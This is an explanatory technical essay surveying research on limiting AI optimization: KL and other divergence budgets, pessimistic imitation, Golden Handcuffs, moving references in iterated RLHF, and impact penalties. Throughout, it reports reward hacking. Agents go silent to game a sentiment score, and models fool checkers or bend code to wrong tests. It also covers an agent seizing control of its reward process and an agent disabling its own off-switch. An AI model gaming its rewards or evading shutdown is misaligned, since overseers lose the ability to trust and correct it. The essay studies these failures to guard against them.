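The growth result sets no limit on how long the wait might be, because it includes events at any future time. "The clock reaches step 10¹⁰⁰" is a simple event, but no system will run that long. For a real deployment, the relevant event is the simplest new one within its lifetime. The theorem also shows only that a high-scoring policy exists within the budget. Harm follows if the system is capable enough to find that policy and if nearly perfect proxy scores require harmful behaviour. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that permanently secures maximum reward by taking control of the process that rewards it.

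Optimization is essential to this failure. An optimizer searches for these patterns, while an imitator that only samples its own predictions would seldom produce them. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject several arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained only to imitate humans would risk causing human extinction.

### The silent teacher

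Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. They used Mixtral, an open-weight model that is now several generations old, as both the base policy and the simulated student. An agent played the teacher. After each student reply, the agent received a reward from 0 to 1, equal to a small sentiment classifier's score for how positive the reply was. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

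Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty for each nat of divergence but couldn't find one that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They built a hard budget into the agent instead. At each token, the network chose what fraction of the remaining budget to spend, and the program then subtracted the sampled token's log ratio from the budget. Three agents had 20 nats per episode and four had 10, but the researchers discarded one of the four because it hadn't learned to get much reward.

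The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher, which tend to produce empty replies from the student. The classifier scores an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The first few empty messages use much of the budget because Mixtral gives them low probability. After that, Mixtral predicts more of them, so continuing uses almost none of the budget. The 20-nat agents also used part of their budget on a one-time switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into each episode. The 10-nat agents had too little budget to make this switch or to make empty messages certain, but they still used most of it to make empty messages more likely.

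Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. It chose the 20-nat agent over the untrained base model in 11.3% of comparisons, and the 10-nat agent over the base model in 15.3%. Between the two agents, it chose the 20-nat one in 17.7% of comparisons.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens with the same budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. If the tokens had been independent, the agent's behaviour at each one would have moved closer to the base model's. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total divergence instead of divergence per token, but with 20 nats the behaviour got worse even though the total hadn't changed.

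They also argue that the agent was further from human teachers than from Mixtral. A 10-nat budget corresponds roughly to behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written something like "I didn't want to bother you." This is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody counted such cases in the training data.

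The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple policy that scored well, but its high score didn't make it simple, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that nearly optimal policies have short descriptions. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues consider both it and their training process too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Training produced a rude teacher rather than a catastrophe. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can use its budget early in a run to make a lasting change in its behaviour, but seven training runs on one task with a deliberately crude reward are little evidence of how often this happens.

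### Measuring from a pessimistic imitator

The proposed repair keeps the KL budget but changes the base policy to a *pessimistic imitator*, a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) for learning from a human demonstrator.

Like the Bayesian imitator, it weighs many models of the demonstrator. It ranks them by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any kept model assigns, instead of the Bayesian imitator's average. These minimums add up to less than one whenever the models disagree, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

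Under an average, a program that predicts a switch to harmful behaviour adds probability to that behaviour. Under a minimum, it can only take probability away from other actions. If the true model μ of the demonstrator is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. So for every action,

ln(π(a)/imitator(a)) ≥ ln(π(a)/μ(a)).

Averaging both sides of the inequality shows that a policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the real demonstrator. The same is true of max divergence, because the inequality holds for each action separately. An action that the demonstrator would never take stays impossible. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w.

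Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrated the imitator with an imaginary travel agent who chooses four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three clients. A client would quit once the choices clearly stopped matching their taste. The example had about half a million candidate models. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which included a request, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of 20 runs.

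The proven limit on questions is much weaker. If θ_t is the chance of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected Σ θ_t³ ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so questions must eventually become rarer. But with the travel agent's settings and equal starting weights, the limit on the sum is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem allows the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any system could run.

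The guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be one of the candidates, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. Designers also have to choose α well below w without knowing w, and nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible account of the demonstrator.

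Alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a further problem in the comments on michaelcohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a forum post about the imitator. Some candidate models might predict people accurately until a chosen moment and then predict something catastrophic. If N such models each start with as much weight as the true one, the imitator might need about N questions to eliminate them. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule that needs far fewer, and Christiano agreed that it settled the number of questions for demonstrators who never randomize. But he thought the harmful models could outweigh the true one by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and that running enough models to be safe would multiply the computation needed for every prediction by a similar factor. Cohen expected a much smaller ratio, because a harmful model has to both work out what people would do and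 decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, and the two didn't resolve the disagreement.

Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would limit what the system can achieve. It would rule out unfamiliar methods whether they are dangerous or merely new, including strategies that no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

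### Golden Handcuffs

The programs that defeat a KL budget can also serve as a safeguard. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent with no divergence budget. It maximizes expected reward at almost every step, but its uncertainty about the world makes it avoid anything new.

The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's Bayesian world model also allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new strategy and much to lose. Before each action, the agent calculates the expected weighted average of its future rewards. If this is −1 or lower, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, chooses the action. To learn from what mentors do, the agent also hands control to one at random times, less and less often.

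The safety proof reuses the idea of a program that behaves normally until E happens. This time the program describes the world instead of a person, and after E it gives a reward of −L forever. The agent can't rule such a world out before E has happened. If worlds like this have total weight s just after E, the expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1)s,

which is −1 or lower whenever s is at least 2/(L + 1). For a simple event, s is at least 2^−(K(E)+c) for some constant c. So if L is large enough, the agent's own optimizing never makes a simple event happen for the first time. A mentor has to do it first.

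If K(E) + c were 20 bits, L would have to be about 2 million, and each further bit would double it. A larger L also means more interruptions. The expected number of steps at which low value triggers a mentor is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where γ is the discount factor and w is the starting weight of the true world. With γ = 0.99 and a true world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 145 billion steps. Because the bound is finite, these interruptions take up a vanishing share of an endless run, but they could fill every step of a real one.

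Ebtekar and Cohen also proved that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost all steps. For any fixed amount, the number of steps on which the agent falls short by more than that amount grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. This improves on Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which also gave a similar agent a guarantee for its whole lifetime, but no such rate.

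Golden Handcuffs is purely theoretical so far, as no computer can run the agent exactly and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The guarantee weakens once a mentor has caused an event, and it doesn't cover harms that take a very long program to describe. The method also blocks good events, so the agent can't be the first to reach a simple outcome that is beyond its mentors. The agent might also build a successor that lacks these restrictions, and a mentor might be unable to stop it.

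### Rare errors with enormous scores

A KL budget can fail even if the base policy is a perfect copy of trusted people. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) traced this to proxies with *heavy-tailed* errors, which make extreme errors much more common than under a normal distribution. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a.

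For any heavy-tailed proxy, some policy provably reaches an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. The policy copies the base policy nearly all the time and very occasionally picks something with an enormous score. For a language model, the result covers the total divergence over a whole text, so it applies to a budget set for the whole run.

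Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. The error has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.87. With probability 10/t, a policy selects an error above some threshold t, and otherwise it copies the base policy. Errors above t average 1.5t, so the average proxy score rises by about 15 for any large t. If an error above t has probability q under the base policy and α under the new policy, the KL divergence is slightly less than α ln(α/q).

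| Threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | Gain in average score | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Max divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 | 16.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 15 | 0.0024 | 10 million | 25.3 |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 15 | 0.00003 | 1 billion | 34.5 |

The average true value doesn't change. If the error had a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, 0.0024 nats could raise the average score by at most 0.06.

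The last two columns show that other divergences are large for this policy. Under the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound of √χ² standard deviations, a gain of 15 needs a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. That bound requires the error to have a finite variance. A similar inequality gives a bound for Rényi divergence of order r, for r above 1, and requires the error raised to the power r/(r − 1) to have a finite average. That power is 2 at order two, approaches 1 as the order rises, and grows without limit as the order falls towards KL's order of one. The bound for max divergence therefore requires only that the error have a finite average. In this example, a 0.1-quantilizer could raise the average error from 1.5 to at most 3.2.

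Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), KL limits gave unstable results when the proxy had heavy tails, and a more reliable measure of quality rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. The two scores rose together more consistently under higher-order Rényi limits. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to prefer chi-squared penalties when developers learn the proxy from limited data, because the penalty can cancel the term that amplifies proxy errors as the policy moves away from the base. KL divergence is never larger than chi-squared divergence, so a cap on chi-squared also caps KL.

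Using a different divergence wouldn't have stopped the silent teacher. Its reward was always between 0 and 1, so heavy tails played no part. The theorem about Bayesian imitators bounds the largest log ratio, so it applies to every Rényi order.

It is unclear whether real proxies have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which score a language model's responses. The larger one's scores for 16,000 ordinary responses looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They couldn't search every possible sequence, so rarer and more extreme scores may exist.

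Developers can remove heavy tails by clipping the proxy to a fixed range. This works poorly when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in share trading, because a trader with clipped rewards has no reason to avoid enormous losses. Light tails alone also don't make a KL limit safe. Kwa and colleagues proved that light-tailed errors allow the true value to keep rising as the penalty relaxes, but their proof assumes that errors are independent of the true value. They think real reward models violate this assumption, because the responses that a model overrates most may also be unusually bad.

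## Budgets that restart from the latest policy each round

The limits discussed so far all restrict divergence from one fixed base policy. But many AI systems improve in rounds, and the limit in each round often covers only the change since the previous round.

Suppose the delivery firm replaces its base policy every quarter with a record of last quarter's trips, all of which the software chose. The original drivers took the riverside lane once in a thousand trips and crashed every time, and the proxy ranks that lane first. In the first quarter, a 0.1-quantilizer takes the lane on one trip in a hundred. The new base policy includes the lane at that rate, so the quantilizer takes it on one trip in ten in the second quarter. In the third, it takes the lane on every trip, as a maximizer would, even though each quarter's increase stays within the tenfold limit.

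### Why small steps can cover a large distance

Max divergences add at most linearly over rounds, as they do within a run, so their sum is still a valid bound. KL divergence offers no such bound across rounds, because it violates the *triangle inequality*, the rule that a direct distance is never longer than a detour through a third point. For example:

- An action's probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and then to 1 in 2.
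- The two steps cost 0.04 and 1.61 nats, but the last policy is 3.91 nats from the first.

The gap can grow quickly. Suppose a policy picks a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each round of training raises the mean by 0.5. Each round's policy then has a KL divergence of 0.5²/2, or 0.125 nats, from the previous round's policy. Over 20 rounds, these divergences sum to 2.5 nats. But the mean has moved by 10, so the last policy's KL divergence from the first is 10²/2, or 50 nats.

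| Rounds | Sum of the per-round costs (nats) | KL from the first policy (nats) | Chance that the first policy exceeds the new mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 1.25 | 12.5 | 0.00003% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 50 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Within a single run, divergences add up because every decision is a separate draw. Here, all 20 rounds revise the distribution of the same draw, so their divergences can't simply be added. The last policy almost always produces a number above 4.75, an event with a base probability of one in a million. Treating 2.5 nats as the total divergence would wrongly imply that this event can happen at most 23% of the time.

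If every round takes an equal step in the same direction, the distance from the first policy after R rounds is R times the sum of the per-round distances. To keep the policy within 2.5 nats of the first one for 20 rounds, each round could move it only 2.5/20², or about 0.006 nats.

The direction of the steps matters as much as their size. If each round moved the mean up or down by 0.5 at random, the moves would partly cancel, and the expected distance after 20 rounds would be exactly 2.5 nats. The sum of the per-round distances is therefore a fair estimate of the total under random drift, but a very poor one under steady pressure from one proxy.

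### Trust regions and clipping

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses moving limits of this kind. *Trust-region* methods require each update to stay near the current policy. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO among the methods that limit the divergence between successive policies.

PPO limits each update by *clipping*, which stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once the ratio of new to old probability passes a threshold such as 1.2. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Path Not Taken* that, for small steps, clipping with a threshold of 1 ± ε keeps the KL divergence of each update to the order of ε², even without a KL penalty. If every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the divergence is at most 0.02 nats. But an action whose probability rises by a factor of 1.2 in each of 100 updates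 becomes about 83 million times as likely.

Developers often add a second limit, a KL penalty that restrains total divergence from a fixed *reference policy*, usually the model before this stage of training. Some developers have dropped this penalty for tasks with rule-based scores, leaving only the limits that restart each round. Others keep it but periodically replace the reference with the latest policy.

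### What reference resets are for

A penalty for distance from a fixed reference grows as the model learns. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, a 2025 method that resets the reference because standard training stalls after a few hundred steps, when the accumulated penalty outweighs the reward.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) described such training at NVIDIA in *Scaling Up RL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in eight successive runs on math, code, science, puzzles and instruction following. When they simply extended the first run, scores on programming-contest problems dropped sharply. When scores dropped or plateaued, they made the latest model the new reference and cleared the optimizer's memory of past updates, and scores rose again. Overall, the model improved by 14.7% in math, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

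Response length increased suddenly at the end of the third run, mainly because the model repeated its answers and failed to stop. The team added a penalty for this in the next two runs. They had also introduced new training data in the third run, so it's unclear whether the resets contributed to the increase.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, argued for resets on theoretical grounds. With a fixed reference, the penalty must be weak if the model is to improve much, and a weak penalty makes training unreliable. They constructed a problem where the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, but training first makes that response exponentially rare, even while the average reward rises. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and make a small, reliable improvement.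 They say the training procedures for the DeepSeek and Kimi models use resets.

If training solves each round exactly, the policy after t rounds is

π_t(a) ∝ b(a) e^(tηr(a)),

where b is the base model, r is the reward and a larger η means a weaker penalty. The 20-round example above follows this formula, with each number as its own reward and η = 0.5. Let C be the average number of tries the base model needs to produce a best response. Huang and colleagues' formula for the exact case puts the policy's shortfall from the highest possible reward at no more than ln C/(ηt). With C = 6, η = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is below 0.1 after 18 rounds.

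This analysis assumes the reward is correct. If the reward is a flawed proxy, the same formula guarantees that the rounds approach the proxy's highest score, which a limit on optimization should prevent.

How far repeated rounds can move the policy from the base model depends on the type of score. With a pass-or-fail score, the exact solution only moves probability from failing responses to passing ones. If the base model passes with probability p, the rounds can at most produce a quantilizer with q = p, so the KL divergence from the base model never exceeds ln(1/p), regardless of the number of rounds. For a problem that the base model solves one time in six, that limit is 1.8 nats. This may partly explain why some researchers cited by Zhu and colleagues have argued that models stay close to the base model throughout such training.

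The ceiling is less reassuring for hard problems. Suppose the base model finds a real solution one time in a million and fools the checker one time in 10,000. After many exact rounds, the model fools the checker 99% of the time.

### Side effects on true reward

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived the same exponential formula in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They pointed out that the ideal result of k rounds with penalty weight β is the same as that of one round with weight β/k. So 20 rounds under a strict penalty permit as much optimization as one round under a penalty a twentieth as strong.

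But resets often raised true reward in the experiments. In the first set, models summarized online posts, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the stand-in for true quality. In the second, models followed general instructions and GPT-4.1-Nano judged their responses. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the trained model's response beat a reference answer.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | With resets |
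|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

A weaker overall penalty explains only part of the gains on summaries. For the smallest Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues kept the reference fixed and weakened the penalty from β to β/2, β/3 and so on, which in theory gives the same result as resetting the reference. This worked better than a constant penalty but worse than resetting. They found that late in each round, after the proxy score had levelled off, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own responses. The next round therefore began in a region where the reward model was more reliable, and a strong penalty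 kept the policy near that region.

This is good evidence that distance from the original policy isn't the same as harm, and that the path of training matters. But average win rates can't show whether a rare, serious failure has become a thousand times more likely, and a cap on total divergence is mainly useful for limiting such increases.

### Retraining the proxy in iterated RLHF

None of those experiments updated the proxy between rounds. Defenders of moving limits can reply that each round usually brings fresh data, so the developer corrects the proxy before its errors build up. *Iterated RLHF* works this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model trains to score well on it. The iterated version collects new comparisons of the latest model's responses, retrains the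 reward model and repeats.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a language model with 410 million parameters, very small by current standards, and reward models with 70 or 160 million. They replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters so they could measure true reward. In each round, they collected preferences for 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 training steps. Most results cover eight repetitions with different random seeds.

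Retraining helped a great deal when each round restarted from the original model and the reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

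The results were much worse when each round continued from the previous round's policy and measured its KL penalty from there. Those policies began later rounds far from the original model. They overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the original model, with preference data combined in the same way, improved every round. Policies that started each round from a weighted average of the last round's starting and final weights improved on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover.

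The failure may not come from the moving penalty alone. Wolf and colleagues blame the uniformity of the policy's responses, which after long training left little to select from. The penalty was also weak in every version. Still, the comparison shows that a better proxy doesn't automatically undo what the policy learned from a worse one. But restarting also throws away useful learning and limits how far the model can improve.

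### When fresh data corrects errors

Retraining on new labels can correct an error only if the labels reflect it. The normal example gives a rough idea of how much correction is enough. If retraining removes a quarter of the accumulated shift before each new push of 0.5, the mean settles at 2, which is 2 nats from the first policy. If it removes only a tenth, the mean settles at 5, or 12.5 nats away. If the labels don't reflect the shift at all, retraining removes none of it, and 20 rounds again take the policy 50 nats away.

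The experiments by Wolf and colleagues made correction easier than it would be with human judges, because the gold model that labelled the data also defined the true reward. Human judges can overlook a drawback in every round, in which case more labels only make the proxy better at predicting their judgements. Retraining may also repeat mistakes if successive proxies have correlated errors.

Another difficulty is that the data comes from the policy itself. Once the policy stops producing some kind of response, new comparisons contain no information about that kind. Changing the reward model also changes the policy, which changes the data for the next reward model. Wolf and colleagues connect this to *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that alter what they predict. A standard theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges, provided that small changes in the model cause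 only small changes in the data. They note that policy optimization generally violates this condition, because a slight change in rewards can change which response is best.

Selection can also happen without anyone intending to train on a reward. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, 2025) simulated a cycle in which users publish the outputs they like and developers train the next model on them. A 4-billion-parameter model attempted 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains. A program kept only the valid plans, and the next generation trained on these and the valid plans from earlier generations. After five generations, the number of solved tasks had risen by 196% in two domains and by 401% in the third.

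Corrêa and colleagues proved that this procedure is a form of reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. In their experiment, a program checked plans exactly, so the selection was sound. In public use, the reward is whatever leads people to keep and share an output, and nobody sets or inspects it. Corrêa and colleagues warn that biases in this selection could accumulate over generations and work against safety training. If people always shared the more appealing half of a model's outputs and each new model copied that half exactly, the fifth generation would produce only the most appealing 1/32 of the original model's outputs.

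### Feedback loops without retraining

A model's behaviour can drift in the same way even when its weights stay fixed, because its outputs change what it reads next. Pan and colleagues (2024) were among the first to study this as *in-context reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes its own earlier outputs and becomes more toxic in order to raise engagement on social media.

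Optimization pressure can also build up when a model revises its own work. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes loops in which one model both writes and judges, and comes to write drafts that exploit its own habits as a judge. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the judge's score in such a loop can keep rising while the true quality falls. *COBALT* (2026) studied models that revise code after seeing test results, some of which were deliberately wrong. Even the latest models at the time often changed their code to satisfy incorrect tests. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

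A divergence budget may miss the loop completely. If the base policy is the deployed model, every log ratio is zero, because the same model assigns the same probabilities given the same text. The loop is then part of the base policy's behaviour, and the guarantee is only as good as the evidence that the whole loop is safe. Tests of single responses to fresh prompts don't provide that evidence.

### Keeping the original reference

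Developers can use a moving reference to make training efficient and still measure the total distance from the original model. *CFA* (2026) takes a related approach to stop image-and-text models from forgetting old skills. It records the original model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs and, throughout training, penalizes the new model for departing from them. It compares outputs because forgetting correlated more closely with changes in the model's behaviour than with the size of changes to its weights.

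For safety, the fixed comparison has to cover the situations in which the system will act. In the 20-round example, a filter that capped the distance from the first policy at 2.5 nats would allow four rounds and block the fifth, which would bring the distance to 3.1 nats. A filter that only added up each round's distance from the previous policy would allow all 20.

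## Splitting one choice into many and delegating to subagents

Capping each decision requires settling what counts as one decision, which is often an engineering detail. Software can pick a delivery route from a list of complete routes, or it can choose a turn at every junction. The same cap allows far more optimization in the second case.

### One plan coded as ten choices

Suppose a plan consists of ten yes-or-no choices, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible plans. The base policy tosses a fair coin for each choice. A chooser must always pick from the better half of its options, like a quantilizer with q = 0.5. With two equally likely options, the better half is just the better option.

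The chooser ranks the two options by the best plan still reachable from each. Its first choice keeps the 512 plans that include the best one, its second keeps 256 of those, and after ten choices only the best plan remains, which is the plan an unlimited maximizer would pick. If the chooser instead had to pick from the better half of whole plans, it would draw one of 512 at random.

If the top-scoring plan has a hidden flaw that does one unit of harm and every other plan is harmless, the base policy's expected harm is 1/1,024. Choosing among whole plans raises it to 1/512, and choosing step by step raises it to 1. The table adds two intermediate divisions, using the same rule of keeping the better half each time.

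| Choices per plan | Options at each choice | Options kept | Plans that can result | Total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 256 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6.93 |

The ranking rule affects which plan wins but not how narrow the selection is. A chooser that ranked each option by immediate human approval would also settle on one plan and use 6.93 nats. But that plan might not have the highest proxy score, because the chooser would no longer look ahead.

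Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) favours removing the look-ahead over limiting the amount of optimization. It predicts that such a limit would reduce performance too much, because it restricts all of an agent's planning, good and bad. Myopic training, which ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon, leaves short tasks unaffected. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which myopic training with approval feedback avoided multi-step reward hacking. In the ten-choice example, this training helps only if the approver can recognize a bad step before the plan is complete.

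### Limits that change with the division

By the chain rule, the total KL divergence of a behaviour is the same however it is divided into decisions. Picking the best plan uses 6.93 nats, whether as one decision or as ten decisions of 0.69 nats each. A budget of 0.69 nats for the whole plan would therefore let the step-by-step chooser make only one of these decisions, and it would have to flip the coin for the other nine.

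A cap on each decision lacks this property. In the reservoir example, the drifting policy used 0.00125 nats per hourly adjustment, which satisfies a cap of 0.01 nats per decision if each adjustment counts as a decision. If a day's 24 adjustments count as one decision, the same behaviour uses 0.03 nats and exceeds the cap.

Ignoring every decision below a threshold is worse. A monitor that ignored decisions under 0.01 nats would record a total of zero after 10,000 hourly adjustments that add up to 12.5 nats. If it recorded each day's adjustments as one decision, it would count all 12.5 nats.

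A total budget can still depend on how finely a choice is split if designers set it in proportion to the number of pieces. *Anchored Decoding* sets its allowance per token, so splitting the same text into twice as many tokens would double its total budget.

For max divergence, the largest log ratio of a whole plan doesn't depend on how the plan is divided into steps, but a bound that adds up each step's largest log ratio can. For example, a plan might have two choices, each of them left or right with equal probability under the base policy. An optimized policy goes left first with probability 3/4. If it goes left, it makes the second choice with equal probability, and if it goes right, it always goes right again. No plan becomes more than 1.5 times as likely as before. But the largest ratios at the two steps are 1.5 and 2, so adding their logs gives a bound of log 3 instead of log 1.5.

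*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) makes a similar objection to *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. Researchers had suggested minimizing empowerment to avoid side effects, but its value depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions.

### Optimization as bits of output

Keeping the better half of the options is one bit of selection, and keeping the best 1/1,024 is ten bits. More generally, a quantilizer that keeps the best fraction q of the options performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits.

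The first half starts with a long list of strategies drawn from the base policy and fixed in advance. An optimizer with n bits of output can name any of the first 2ⁿ entries. The chance that at least one of them belongs to the top 1/2ⁿ of strategies is about 63%. Three more bits let the optimizer choose from eight times as many entries and raise the chance to 99.97%. So an optimizer with a few extra bits almost always does at least as well as the worst strategy the quantilizer might pick.

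Conversely, a quantilizer can match the n-bit optimizer if the base policy gives every strategy with an n-bit description a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁺ᶜ, for some constant c. The best n-bit strategy then has at least that probability, so a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ⁺ᶜ draws only from strategies that score at least as well.

The equivalence between a quantilizer and a powerful optimizer behind a very narrow output channel concerns only the scores of the strategies they choose, so the quantilizer may still be safer. A powerful optimizer might affect the world through something other than its official output, such as a hardware fault, while a program that samples and ranks human-like actions may have no tendency to do so. The assumption about short descriptions is also natural for random computer programs but not for human behaviour. With a model of people as the base policy, two bits let the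 optimizer choose among only four samples of what a person might do.

The comparison does show that a little selection can start a powerful process. Picking one command from a menu of 1,024 takes only ten bits, and that command could launch a program that searches a million plans.

### Why a mild optimizer might build a strong one

In *Mild optimization*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the goal as an AI that, when asked to paint one car pink, paints one car pink and stops. A *satisficer*, which accepts any plan above some threshold, doesn't guarantee this. If the rule is to achieve at least a 95% chance of a pink car, the satisficer can accept a plan with a 99.999999% chance, however extreme its methods, or a plan to build a maximizer to do the job.

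Yudkowsky calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but also of other ways. The extra optimization can come from something simpler than a complete second agent. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a target, and many steps in a plan could include a small search for the best option.

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer has a reason to turn itself into a maximizer, because a maximizer does at least as well on average as a satisficer with the same goal. If a suitable plan is complicated and self-modification is easy, becoming a maximizer is the simplest way for the satisficer to reach its threshold.

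A commenter called BruceyB gave this example. Sally accepts anything with an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss her expected value is 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, and her expected value would be exactly 9. She can therefore meet her threshold by rewriting herself as a maximizer before the toss.

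This again depends on what counts as one choice. If Sally chose a whole strategy before the toss, she could commit to refusing the 9 without rewriting herself. If her ordinary behaviour already met the threshold, she would have no reason to rewrite herself, though the definition would still allow it. Armstrong's argument therefore shows that satisficing permits, and sometimes requires, a dangerous step, but not that every satisficer will take it.

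### A subagent under an impact penalty

Another approach leaves the optimizer at full strength but penalizes it for changing the world too much. Turner and colleagues developed *attainable utility preservation*, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions Rᵢ, and the penalty for action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

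Here ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect from goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent maximizes its main reward minus a weighted, rescaled version of this sum. In small grid games, as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects.

The *stepwise baseline* compares each action with a single step of inaction. Turner and colleagues chose it because the alternatives created bad incentives. Comparing with the starting state penalizes natural changes, such as the moving hands of a clock. Comparing with a world where the agent never acted can lead a robot to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then throw the vase away to cancel the penalty.

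But one step is sometimes too short for a large effect to show. In one game, the agent shuts down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If survival is the only auxiliary goal, worth 1 per step with a discount factor γ of 0.996, disabling the switch at once gives a survival value of 250, and waiting one step before disabling it gives 249. The penalty for disabling it at once is therefore only 1, even though continued inaction would lead to shutdown. A version of the agent that learned without a world model did disable the switch. Simulating several further steps of inaction after each action corrects this error.

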